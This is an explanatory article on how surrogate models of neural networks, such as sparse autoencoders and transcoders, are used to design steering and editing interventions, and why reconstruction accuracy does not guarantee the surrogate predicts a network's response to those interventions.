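# When interventions designed on learned surrogates of a neural network can be trusted

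## What does it mean to design an intervention on a surrogate?

In research on neural networks, a surrogate is a simpler model that people fit to the internals of a trained network and then use in its place. They use surrogates to explain what the network computes and to design interventions, which are deliberate changes to the network's internal state or stored parameters meant to alter its behaviour, for example to make a chatbot less abusive or correct a fact it gets wrong. The designer uses the surrogate to work out which change should have the desired effect, then makes that change in the real network, which may not respond as the surrogate did.

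### What there is to change

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,304 of them in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector. For the vector x at one position, a layer does this:

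x ← x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream. Every part only adds to the stream, so one can always split it back into the contributions of the earlier parts (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token that could come next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

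The weights are the numbers in the matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each text: the residual stream at every layer, the outputs of attention, and the values of individual neurons inside an MLP.

Steering changes activations while the network runs. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, set it beside fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. In its usual form it adds a vector v to the residual stream at some layer,

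h ← h + αv

where h is the activation there and α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to average the activations over prompts that show a behaviour, average them again over prompts that show its opposite, and subtract. Leave the vector out on the next run and the network behaves as before.

Researchers also overwrite activations. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) lists setting an activation, zeroing it, adding to it, and patching it, which means replacing it with the value recorded in another run. Zeroing is the simplest kind of ablation, which means removing part of the network to see what stops working. Another kind replaces the activation with its average value. Either can create an off-distribution activation, an internal state that the network does not produce on ordinary inputs. For this reason, *AtP* (2024) defines a component's effect using only values that occur on some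 prompt, which excludes both kinds of ablation.

Weight editing changes the model's weight matrices, W ← W + ΔW, and the change applies to every later text. Rank-one model editing (ROME), a well-known method for editing facts, uses a ΔW that is the product of a single column and a single row. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses ROME as its example of an intervention meant to change a few chosen facts and little else. The output of many weight matrices is added to the residual stream, the same space that a steering vector occupies, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses this to turn steering vectors into edits of particular matrices.

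### The surrogates

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes neurons awkward units for planning a change. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better ones. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

ĥ = b + Dz, where z = encoder(h)

The columns of D are directions called features, and a feature may respond to something a person can name, such as months of the year. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty for using many features at once. To intervene, a researcher changes the coefficients from z to z′. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give the careful way to apply this change to the real network, which is to set h′ = h + D(z′ − z). This keeps whatever part of h the SAE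 failed to rebuild, so the measured effect excludes the damage that a poor reconstruction would do.

An SAE describes a state of the network, and a transcoder describes a step of its computation. It takes the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, again through sparse features:

TC(x) = D · ReLU(Ex + b₁) + b₂ ≈ MLP(x)

Here E is the encoder matrix and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The features far outnumber the dimensions of the input; *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 of them each. In this per-layer form, a transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output there and at every later layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the prediction for layer ℓ as a sum over the feature activations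 a of all layers up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

A replacement model substitutes these predictions for the MLP outputs and leaves attention unchanged. With per-layer transcoders, each layer computes x ← x + attention(x, earlier positions) and then x ← x + TC(x). Small errors can grow from layer to layer, because the transcoders were trained on activations of the real network, but inside the replacement model each one receives states that earlier transcoders helped to produce. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also build a local replacement model for one prompt at a time. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values on that prompt and add a constant to cancel each reconstruction error, so the model's outputs on that prompt match the real network's exactly.

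A linearised layer needs no training, only calculus. Choose a typical state of the network and compute the Jacobian A there, the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, then track a deviation δz from the typical state through layer k:

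δz(k+1) ≈ A(k) δz(k) + δu(k)

where δu(k) is the steering vector added at that layer. Attribution patching applies the same idea to the whole network at once. It multiplies an intended change in an activation by the derivative of the output score with respect to that activation, and takes the product as the estimated effect.

One can also skip the internals and model only the response. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, fit an effect model

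ŷ = vM + b

in which v is a steering vector and ŷ is the predicted change in the SAE features of the text that the steered network goes on to write. An SAE or a transcoder learns from undisturbed runs. This surrogate learns from interventions, since each of its training examples is a steering vector paired with its measured effect.

A smaller network can serve as a surrogate for a larger one, given a way to translate between them. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, run both on the same text and fit a matrix Q and an offset p so that

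h(large) ≈ Q h(small) + p

They find a steering vector v in the small model and use Qv + p in the large one.

The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, puts ordinary prose where an SAE has coefficients. One language model, the verbaliser V, writes a description t of an activation, and a second, the reconstructor R, turns the description back into an activation:

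ĥ = R(t), where t = V(h)

Training rewards a small ‖h − ĥ‖². To design an intervention, a researcher edits the description t into t′, for example by changing a rabbit to a mouse, and steers along R(t′) − R(t). The surrogate is large, since both halves start out as copies of the network under study, but the text between them is simple.

### The design loop and the transfer gap

Designing on a surrogate takes four steps:

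1. Fit the surrogate on activations recorded from the real network.
2. Search the surrogate for an intervention with the wanted effect.
3. Apply that intervention to the real network.
4. Measure what the real network does.

Suppose the aim is to make Gemma-2-2B write about London. Chalnev and colleagues first steer the network with 50,000 different vectors, record the SAE features of the resulting text, and fit M and b. They then design the intervention using only algebra, by taking the column of M for the London feature and subtracting a direction tied to b, which captures the features that rise whichever vector is used. To test the result, they add it to the residual stream and have another language model grade the generated text for subject and coherence. Tests on the network can also be used to correct the surrogate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang,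 Zheng and Wang, 2026) measures a few interventions exactly and uses the surrogate's errors on them to correct its estimates for the rest.

A little notation keeps prediction and measurement apart. Let u stand for an intervention, meaning the place, direction and strength of a change, and c for the context, meaning the prompt and any text generated so far. Choose a number that captures the behaviour, perhaps the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, or the average grade over many generated texts. The real effect f(u, c) is how much that number changes when the real network runs with u in context c, compared with a run without it. The predicted effect f̂(u, c), read "f-hat", is the change that the surrogate gives for the same intervention in the same context. The transfer gap is the difference:

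transfer gap = f̂(u, c) − f(u, c)

If the surrogate predicts that a vector will raise the share of answers mentioning London by 40 percentage points and the share rises by 25, the gap is 15 points. The gap is negative when the predicted increase is too small. Zhang and colleagues use the same three quantities but subtract the estimate from the exact effect, so their gap has the opposite sign.

Applying "the same intervention" to the real network requires a translation. A change of SAE coefficients has to be converted into a change of activation, D(z′ − z), and a vector from a small model has to go through Q and p. Errors in that translation count towards the gap. The gap also depends on both the intervention u and the context c. For example, a vector that does what the surrogate predicted on questions about travel may do something else on questions about tax. Any claim that a surrogate is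 good enough therefore applies only to some range of interventions and contexts.

### Reconstruction accuracy and interventional fidelity

People usually grade surrogates on reconstruction accuracy rather than on the transfer gap. Reconstruction accuracy is how closely a surrogate reproduces the real network's activations or outputs when nobody intervenes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that always outputs the average activation. Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP with a transcoder and measure how much worse the network gets at predicting the next token. Ameisen and colleagues measure how often their replacement model and the real network rank the same token first.

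None of these measures includes the intervention u. Interventional fidelity is how closely f̂(u, c) follows f(u, c) over the interventions that someone might use. With no intervention, both effects are zero by definition, so the gap between them is zero for every surrogate, good or bad. A good reconstruction score does not by itself limit the gap once there is an intervention.

The local replacement model is the clearest example. Its reconstruction is perfect on the prompt it was built for, because its builders added the corrections needed to make it so, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may still use different mechanisms from the real network. They propose testing this by perturbing both and comparing the responses, and they call the degree of match mechanistic faithfulness. They compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate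 further away. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with a similar warning that a transcoder can predict the network's output accurately without computing it in the same way.

For small interventions, one can directly compare the surrogate's Jacobian with the real layer's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) makes this comparison for transcoders and MLPs, alongside the usual reconstruction error. Large interventions require running both models with the intervention in place.

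Fidelity in this sense requires less than a correct explanation does. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between whether a feature has a clear meaning, whether the network uses it, and whether editing it achieves a task. They note that an edit can succeed even when the account of the mechanism is wrong. If someone only wants to change the behaviour, a small transfer gap over the relevant u and c is enough.

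### Why not use the real network throughout?

The real network is usually available, and running it is the better way to test a handful of candidate interventions. But measuring the effect of each of 10,000 neurons on each of 1,000 prompts takes ten million runs. Attribution patching estimates all of those effects with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, or 3,000 passes for 1,000 pairs. *AtP* notes that the largest models may have billions of components to examine. Steering vectors can't be tested exhaustively, because they vary continuously in thousands of dimensions. Even choosing the steering strength α takes a lot of computation. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes the traditional method as a grid search that requires generating complete texts at every strength, and offers a predictor of success to shorten the search.

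Feedback during generation is another reason. A fixed steering vector pushes equally hard whether or not the network already behaves as wanted. Skifstad and colleagues instead compute the push at each layer from the current activation z:

u = (β* − v·z) Kv

Here v is the direction of the wanted feature, v·z is how strongly that feature is present, β* is the target, and K is a matrix precomputed from the Jacobians. K accounts for how the intervention will propagate through later layers. Computing the intervention at run time takes a few multiplications, whereas solving the same control problem with the full nonlinear network would be slow or intractable.

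The remaining reason is that people want to understand what they are changing. A list of 2,304 numbers is hard for a reader to interpret, while a labelled feature, a graph of features that lead to an answer, or a written description at least suggests what to alter and what else might change with it. Chalnev and colleagues describe a feature that responds to months following a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the network write the digits of years. Someone relying on the label "months" would have expected months, and that expectation is also an f̂(u, c), though nobody wrote it down.

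## Why can a surrogate that predicts a network well be wrong about interventions?

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, that are equal in every recorded example. The network computes 2·x1 and ignores x2, but a surrogate fitted to those examples computes x1 + x2. The two agree on all the recorded data. For example, both output 2 for (1, 1) and 6 for (3, 3). If an intervention changes x2 from 1 to 0 in the input (1, 1), the network still outputs 2 because it doesn't use x2, while the surrogate's output drops to 1. The predicted effect is −1, the real effect is 0, and the transfer gap is −1.

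More data won't help as long as x1 and x2 stay equal. Any surrogate of the form a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2 fits perfectly, so the choice of a depends on something other than the data. If training also penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is common, the result is a = 1, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². That surrogate is wrong here. It still gets some interventions right, such as raising both inputs by 1, which raises its output and the network's by 2, but it is wrong about changes that make x1 and x2 differ.

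Real activations are rarely exactly equal, but nearly equal activations cause almost the same problem. Suppose x1 has a standard deviation of 1 and x2 typically differs from it by 0.01. The surrogate's error on the data is then about 0.01, which leaves 0.0025% of the output's variance unexplained. Setting x2 to 0 at (1, 1) still produces an error of 1, a hundred times as large.

The usual training objective for transcoders leaves the same kind of choice open. Dunefsky and colleagues minimise, over recorded inputs x,

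‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

where ‖z(x)‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations and λ sets how much sparsity matters. They call the first term the faithfulness loss, but it only compares outputs on recorded inputs. When several transcoders do about equally well on it, the sparsity penalty decides between them, and a sparser transcoder need not respond to interventions more like the real MLP.

### Memorising what the network does not

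In an informal note that he presents as preliminary, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows the penalty choosing badly. The real network takes absolute values, using two neurons for each coordinate:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ) = |xᵢ|

Each coordinate of a training input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs finds the two-neuron solution easily. Olah then made one fixed input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned an additional feature:

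y ← y + p · ReLU(w p·x − b)

This memorised feature detects p and outputs p. The network has no such feature, since it handles each coordinate separately. Olah calls this mismatch mechanistic unfaithfulness. It arises from sparsity, because handling p the way the network does takes three active features, while the memorised feature needs only one. That saving matters more when p is frequent and when training penalises active features heavily, and Olah found that the product of these two quantities controls whether the feature forms.

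Suppose w = 1 and b = 2, so that the feature outputs exactly p when the input is p. If we then set the third coordinate to 0, the network's output changes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0), because the network doesn't link the three coordinates. The feature, however, switches off completely, which removes its contribution to all three outputs. Other features in a trained transcoder may make up part of that loss.

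Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, describes transcoders that represent addition with a lookup table of very specific features, such as one for 6 + 9 ending in 5. Other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. Lindsey and colleagues grant that the table is accurate in a sense, but it misses this structure.

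### Matching the Jacobian

At p, the memorising transcoder and the network have the same output but different Jacobians. For the first three coordinates, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorised feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere. Olah therefore tried adding the difference to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

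The norm is the Frobenius norm, so the loss is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the Jacobians. In the example with x1 and x2, the Jacobians are (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the loss is 1² + 1² = 2 even though the reconstruction error is zero.

For a layer with 2,304 inputs and outputs, each Jacobian has more than five million entries, far too many to compute for every token. Olah uses random vectors v instead:

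average over v of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the cross terms in ‖Av‖² average out to zero, where A is the difference between the Jacobians. Only the squared entries of A remain, so the average equals the full loss. Multiplying the Jacobians by v takes little computation with backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training. The product J_MLP v is the rate at which the MLP's output changes when someone pushes its input slightly in the direction v. The loss therefore trains the surrogate on tiny random interventions, which ordinary recordings do not contain.

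In the toy model this removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three coordinates were still slightly wrong. Training can also lower the loss without finding the right mechanism. A feature with large weights has large derivatives, but a very negative bias can keep it barely active, so it adds almost nothing to a penalty on total activation. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call this gradient masking. Olah reports that a tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features, helps significantly.

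Olah also thinks that a surrogate can match a network's Jacobian too closely. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several shared neurons, which is called superposition. If one active feature covers ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones for other features those neurons help to represent. Olah regards the weak responses as artefacts that a surrogate needn't model. That seems right for an explanation, but someone designing an intervention has less reason to ignore them, because the real network will produce those responses whether or not they mean anything.

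Matching the network's Jacobian on recorded inputs also ensures accuracy only for small changes to those inputs. For example, if the network computes |x| and every recorded x is positive, the surrogate y = x matches its value and slope on all the data. But if an intervention sets x to −1, the surrogate predicts −1 while the network outputs 1.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs by cosine similarity in an 18-layer language model, and the match appeared to get worse as transcoders got larger. Part of the mismatch is built into the transcoder, because one with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, a limit the MLP doesn't have. In one middle-to-late layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the Jacobians agree up to scale. Nearly all of that similarity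 came from features that closely copy single neurons of the MLP. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built an alternative to transcoders, a surrogate that keeps only the MLP's most active neurons and passes their output through a fitted linear map. It reconstructed activations worse than transcoders did but preserved the network's next-token predictions better. Choosing between the two by reconstruction accuracy would therefore favor the transcoder, even though it distorts the network's output more.

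### Skipping a step

Olah expects limits to how much a per-layer transcoder's computation can differ from the network's, because the transcoder has to reproduce the network's state after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that must hold the same memory contents after each step are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to differ, since its early features can predict the outputs of later layers directly.

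Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, test what happens with that freedom on a small network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, a to d, each either +1 (true) or −1 (false), and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

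g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f equals 1. If c and d differ, either g or h equals 1. The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, and i equals 1 only in that case.

With enough features and sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer in a single step. A per-layer transcoder was just as accurate but kept the second step, reading e to h as the network does.

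Training covered every possible input, so no held-out prompt could have exposed the difference, but an intervention can. Let a and c be +1 and b and d be −1, so that e, g and i all equal 1. If we then set e to 0 after the first layer, the sum in the real network falls from 2 to 1, and i falls to 0. The surrogate predicts i from features that read a to d, which haven't changed, so it still predicts 1 as long as its second-layer features stay off.

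The shortcut wins because of how the penalty prices it. In the form that the software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) uses, each feature costs

tanh(C · z · ‖W‖)

where z is its activation, C is a constant, and W joins the feature's decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector. If a feature writes to N layers with vectors of length 1, the joined vector has length √N. Separate features at each layer would have lengths adding up to N. Before the tanh, then, writing to nine layers costs 3 instead of 9, and the tanh levels off, so a strongly active feature pays almost nothing for writing to further layers. TopK transcoders simply cap the number of active features, which makes the additional writing free. It usually takes many more features to do a deep computation in one step, but most of them are inactive on any given input, and inactive features cost nothing.

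If this account is right, cross-layer transcoders of real language models should compute too much in their early layers. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. When they trained per-layer transcoders jointly in the same way, the counts were similar at every layer. They also traced which features contributed to the top-ranked next token in Gemma-2-2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily with depth.

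The pattern is milder in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let training distribute 360 active features per token over the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received the most, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, received 13.8, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early features can write to later layers with little additional overhead. So the incentive to use early features affects the allocation here too, but so do differences in how hard the layers are to reconstruct.

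For example, Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Per-layer transcoders contain late features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. When Lange and colleagues steered against these features, the model wrote "selling" instead, and the same steering also changed the verb form in a licence they had made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features. In its account, the words of the licence led almost directly to the answer, so anyone working from it would have missed a usable intervention.

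This doesn't prove that the cross-layer account is wrong. A direction can affect the output when someone intervenes on it even if the network doesn't normally rely on it. Nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, so the account can't be checked against it. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the false structure could instead come from the per-layer transcoders. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists reliable detection of unfaithful cross-layer explanations as an open question. The most direct fix is to penalize each decoder vector separately. One researcher who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

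### Does the mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

In an online discussion of this work, a reader asked for inputs on which the toy transcoder and the network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The reader thought unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about behaviour off the training distribution. Lange agreed that the test would be useful but argued that faithfulness is a stronger claim than correct predictions on new inputs. For example, two systems with different internal circuits might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so no input would distinguish them.

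Another reader asked whether the missing step would matter if a one-layer surrogate could be right on every input. Lange replied that a cross-layer transcoder is meant to teach people how the network solved the task, and the network solved it in two steps.

Whether accurate prediction is enough depends on where the intervention makes its change. If people only change the prompt, a surrogate that gives the right output for every prompt is good enough, and the reader's criterion is sensible. But steering and ablation change states in the middle of the computation. If someone halves the running total during repeated addition, the final answer changes, but the school method has no such total to halve. Someone who plans to edit an intermediate value therefore needs a surrogate that has that value and uses it as the network does. The two positions nearly agree if "off-distribution" includes internal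 states as well as inputs. The XOR surrogate, for example, is right on every input but wrong on the internal state in which e is zero.

### An earlier warning from simplified transformers

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran a test like the reader's before transcoders were common. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, first circulated in 2023, they simplified small transformers and compared each simplified model with its original on unfamiliar inputs.

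Friedman and colleagues mainly studied bracket matching, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. An attention layer determines which earlier positions to read by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. They simplified these vectors in the second layer, either by keeping only the directions in which they varied most or by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster. With four of the 32 dimensions kept, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The simplification had preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost detail about the exact depth, which the original needed for the harder cases.

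A simplified version could also make the original model look more accurate than it was. A third simplification made the layer read only from the position with the highest score. It matched the original closely on every test except deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version did slightly better.

They then trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified and original models agreed consistently less often in the new languages. The gap was largest when they simplified a single attention head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. Agreement on repeated words was then 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Java with deeper nesting showed no clear gap. SCAN, a task of translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, showed no clear gap for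 a verb used in new combinations and a small gap for longer sequences. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always break a surrogate, but they do when the network starts to depend on something that the simplification removed.

Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified one part at a time. They thought that fitting the simplifications on more varied data might close some of the gaps, but a simplification can still drop features that matter for generalisation because they account for too little variance.

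Later work has checked surrogates against known internal parts as well as outputs. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at once. They then fitted a transcoder of the same size and sparsity to one layer, so an exact copy was possible. Its reconstruction error was 1%, but the average cosine similarity between the true output vectors and their closest matches was 0.709. An SAE did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465. Predicting a layer's output from its input therefore seems to recover the mechanism better than reconstructing the output from itself, but even with an error of 1%, the recovered parts differed noticeably from the real ones.

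### Learning from interventions

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) traces the difficulty to the form of the surrogate. A transcoder computes differently from the layer it imitates, so its features don't correspond to particular weights. That makes it hard to plan a precise weight edit or to predict the network's behaviour on a different kind of text. The paper's alternative splits the network's own weight matrices into many simple pieces, which have to add up to the original weights. For each input, training searches for a few pieces that are enough to produce the output. It then removes the others, wholly or partly, in combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible, and penalises any change.

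Ablations are therefore part of the training data, and a decomposition that works only on the intact network scores badly. So far Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and made an edit by hand as a proof of concept. A decomposition that holds up under these ablations may still fail under other interventions, such as adding a large steering vector.

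The evidence has to include some kind of intervention, though, as a linear example shows. Suppose a layer computes Ax and the surrogate computes Bx. A perfect fit means that (B − A)x = 0 for every recorded x. If someone adds a steering vector v, the transfer gap is (B − A)v. The recordings guarantee a zero gap only if v is a linear combination of recorded activations, and for nonlinear layers they don't guarantee it even then. More recordings of the undisturbed network add nothing if they lie in the span of the earlier ones. One has to perturb the real network along v and measure the result, as Ameisen and colleagues did to check their replacement model.

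## How closely do feature-level surrogates match the real network when it is perturbed?

Ameisen and colleagues ran their perturbation tests on 18L, an 18-layer language model that Anthropic trained for research. They fitted cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features to the model. The largest transcoder uses about 88 features per token and has a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced the MLPs outright, the resulting model's top-ranked next token matched 18L's on half of the test prompts. The test set included only tokens that 18L predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the score.

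Most of the perturbation tests used the local replacement model, whose frozen attention and constant error terms make it match the real network exactly on the prompt it was built for. Any difference after a perturbation therefore comes from how the two models respond to it. Attention was also frozen in the real network. This is fair to the transcoder, which imitates only the MLPs, but an ordinary intervention also changes the inputs to the attention heads, and these tests don't measure that part of the transfer gap.

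### Do the graph's strongest links hold up?

The local replacement model can be drawn as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the output logits. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another:

effect of s on t = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of feature s and w(s→t) is the slope, the change in t per unit of s. A feature can also act through chains of other features. To count those paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and collect the results in a matrix N. The total influence is then

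B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where N² covers the paths with two edges, N³ those with three, and so on.

When each feature in the graph was ablated on 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between its influence on later features and the measured change in their activations was 0.72. This statistic is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The graph is therefore fairly good at finding large effects, but the test doesn't measure whether it gets their direction right, because both quantities ignore signs.

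Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, did check the direction. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn, which keeps the number of nodes in a long chat's graph manageable. They compared these with ordinary per-token SAEs and with a nested design that learns both kinds of feature. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 recorded conversations between people and chatbots, and took the 40 strongest edges in each of the three graphs for each conversation. For each edge, they added a vector of length 1 along the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature's score before any threshold was applied.

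Nearly all of the 36,000 interventions moved the target in the predicted direction, and the lowest agreement on any graph was 95%. The choice of edges made this test easier, since sign errors are more likely among weak edges. The predicted sizes were less accurate. Their correlation with the measured effects fell as conversations grew from two turns to six, and it was weaker for turn-averaged features than for the other two kinds. Der and colleagues think that longer texts accumulate more of the higher-order effects that a derivative leaves out. Part of the mismatch comes from the test, because an edge weight includes how active the source feature was, while the added vector had the same length for every feature. The correlation would therefore have been imperfect even in a linear network.

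### Following a perturbation through the layers

Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed both models at one token and compared how each model's whole internal state changed from its undisturbed value. Some perturbations were random directions. Others were the encoder vectors of features, which are the directions the transcoder is most sensitive to. The rest were changes to the activation of an earlier feature, which they think keep the network closest to its ordinary states.

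One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity between the predicted and real changes was about 0.8. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, compared with 1 for a surrogate that predicts no change. Two changes of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would give the same error (1 + 1 − 2 · 0.8 = 0.4), so the replacement model seems to get the size of the change about right and the direction mostly right. The error is still about 63% as long as the real change (√0.4 ≈ 0.63).

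Further on, as the errors compound, the direction of the predicted change gets gradually less accurate, and its size can be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. A transformer rescales the residual stream before passing it to each part. If a perturbation doubles the stream's length, the real network divides by twice as much, but the local replacement model still divides by the original value and so passes the perturbation on at full strength.

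Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but responded to perturbations slightly less faithfully, with worse errors in the size of the response. Results from Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest one possible reason. In a series of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they identified the features that reappeared when they retrained from a different random start. These accounted for 29.6% of feature activations in a dictionary of 32,000 features, but only 13.7% in one with a million. Larger dictionaries may therefore respond less faithfully because they rely more on features that don't reappear, if those features also have less basis in the network. Nobody has tested this explanation on 18L.

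Per-layer transcoders had broadly the same cosine similarities as cross-layer transcoders, although one might expect them to do clearly better because cross-layer transcoders can learn shortcuts. Their error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest models it grew somewhat faster than that of cross-layer transcoders.

### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

With a cross-layer transcoder, it isn't obvious how to apply "the same intervention" to the real network. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and that in the real network the rise at layer 2 causes the rise at layer 3. If a researcher adds 1 at layer 2, the output at layer 3 also rises by 1. Adding the feature's contribution at layer 3 as well makes the rise there 2. Ameisen and colleagues call this double counting, and it could become severe over many layers.

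Constrained patching avoids counting the effects of a change twice. It computes the altered MLP outputs once, from the undisturbed run, holds the MLPs at those values up to a chosen layer, and runs the network normally from there. MLPs within the patched range can't respond to the change, so knock-on effects inside that range are lost too. The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the transcoder's features after each change. It includes the knock-on effects, but it requires repeated encoding and decoding, and the errors can cascade.

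Constrained patching makes part of the test too easy. With attention frozen, a direct edge from feature A to feature B multiplies A's decoder vectors by B's encoder vector through fixed linear weights. The patched network contains the same weights, so the measured effect on B is almost certain to agree with the graph, and it must agree if the patch ends at B's layer. Suppose the graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the logit of some word. Suppressing A will lower B whatever the real mechanism is, so only the effects on C and the word are informative. Some of the 0.72 correlation presumably comes from direct links like the one from A to B, where agreement was almost guaranteed.

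In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also adjusted the strength and location of their interventions to get clear effects. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so they set features to negative multiples of their original values. For example, 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the sign of a feature that promotes an A as the answer's second letter had only a minor effect, and they saw a clear effect only at −5 times its original value. When they added features that weren't active on a prompt, they often used activations well above the usual range. They suspect that each perturbation captures only part of the mechanism. They also tried several end layers for each patch and reported the one with the largest effect. These experiments show that the predicted effect appears at some strength and some layer, but a designer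 would need the surrogate to predict which strength and which layer.

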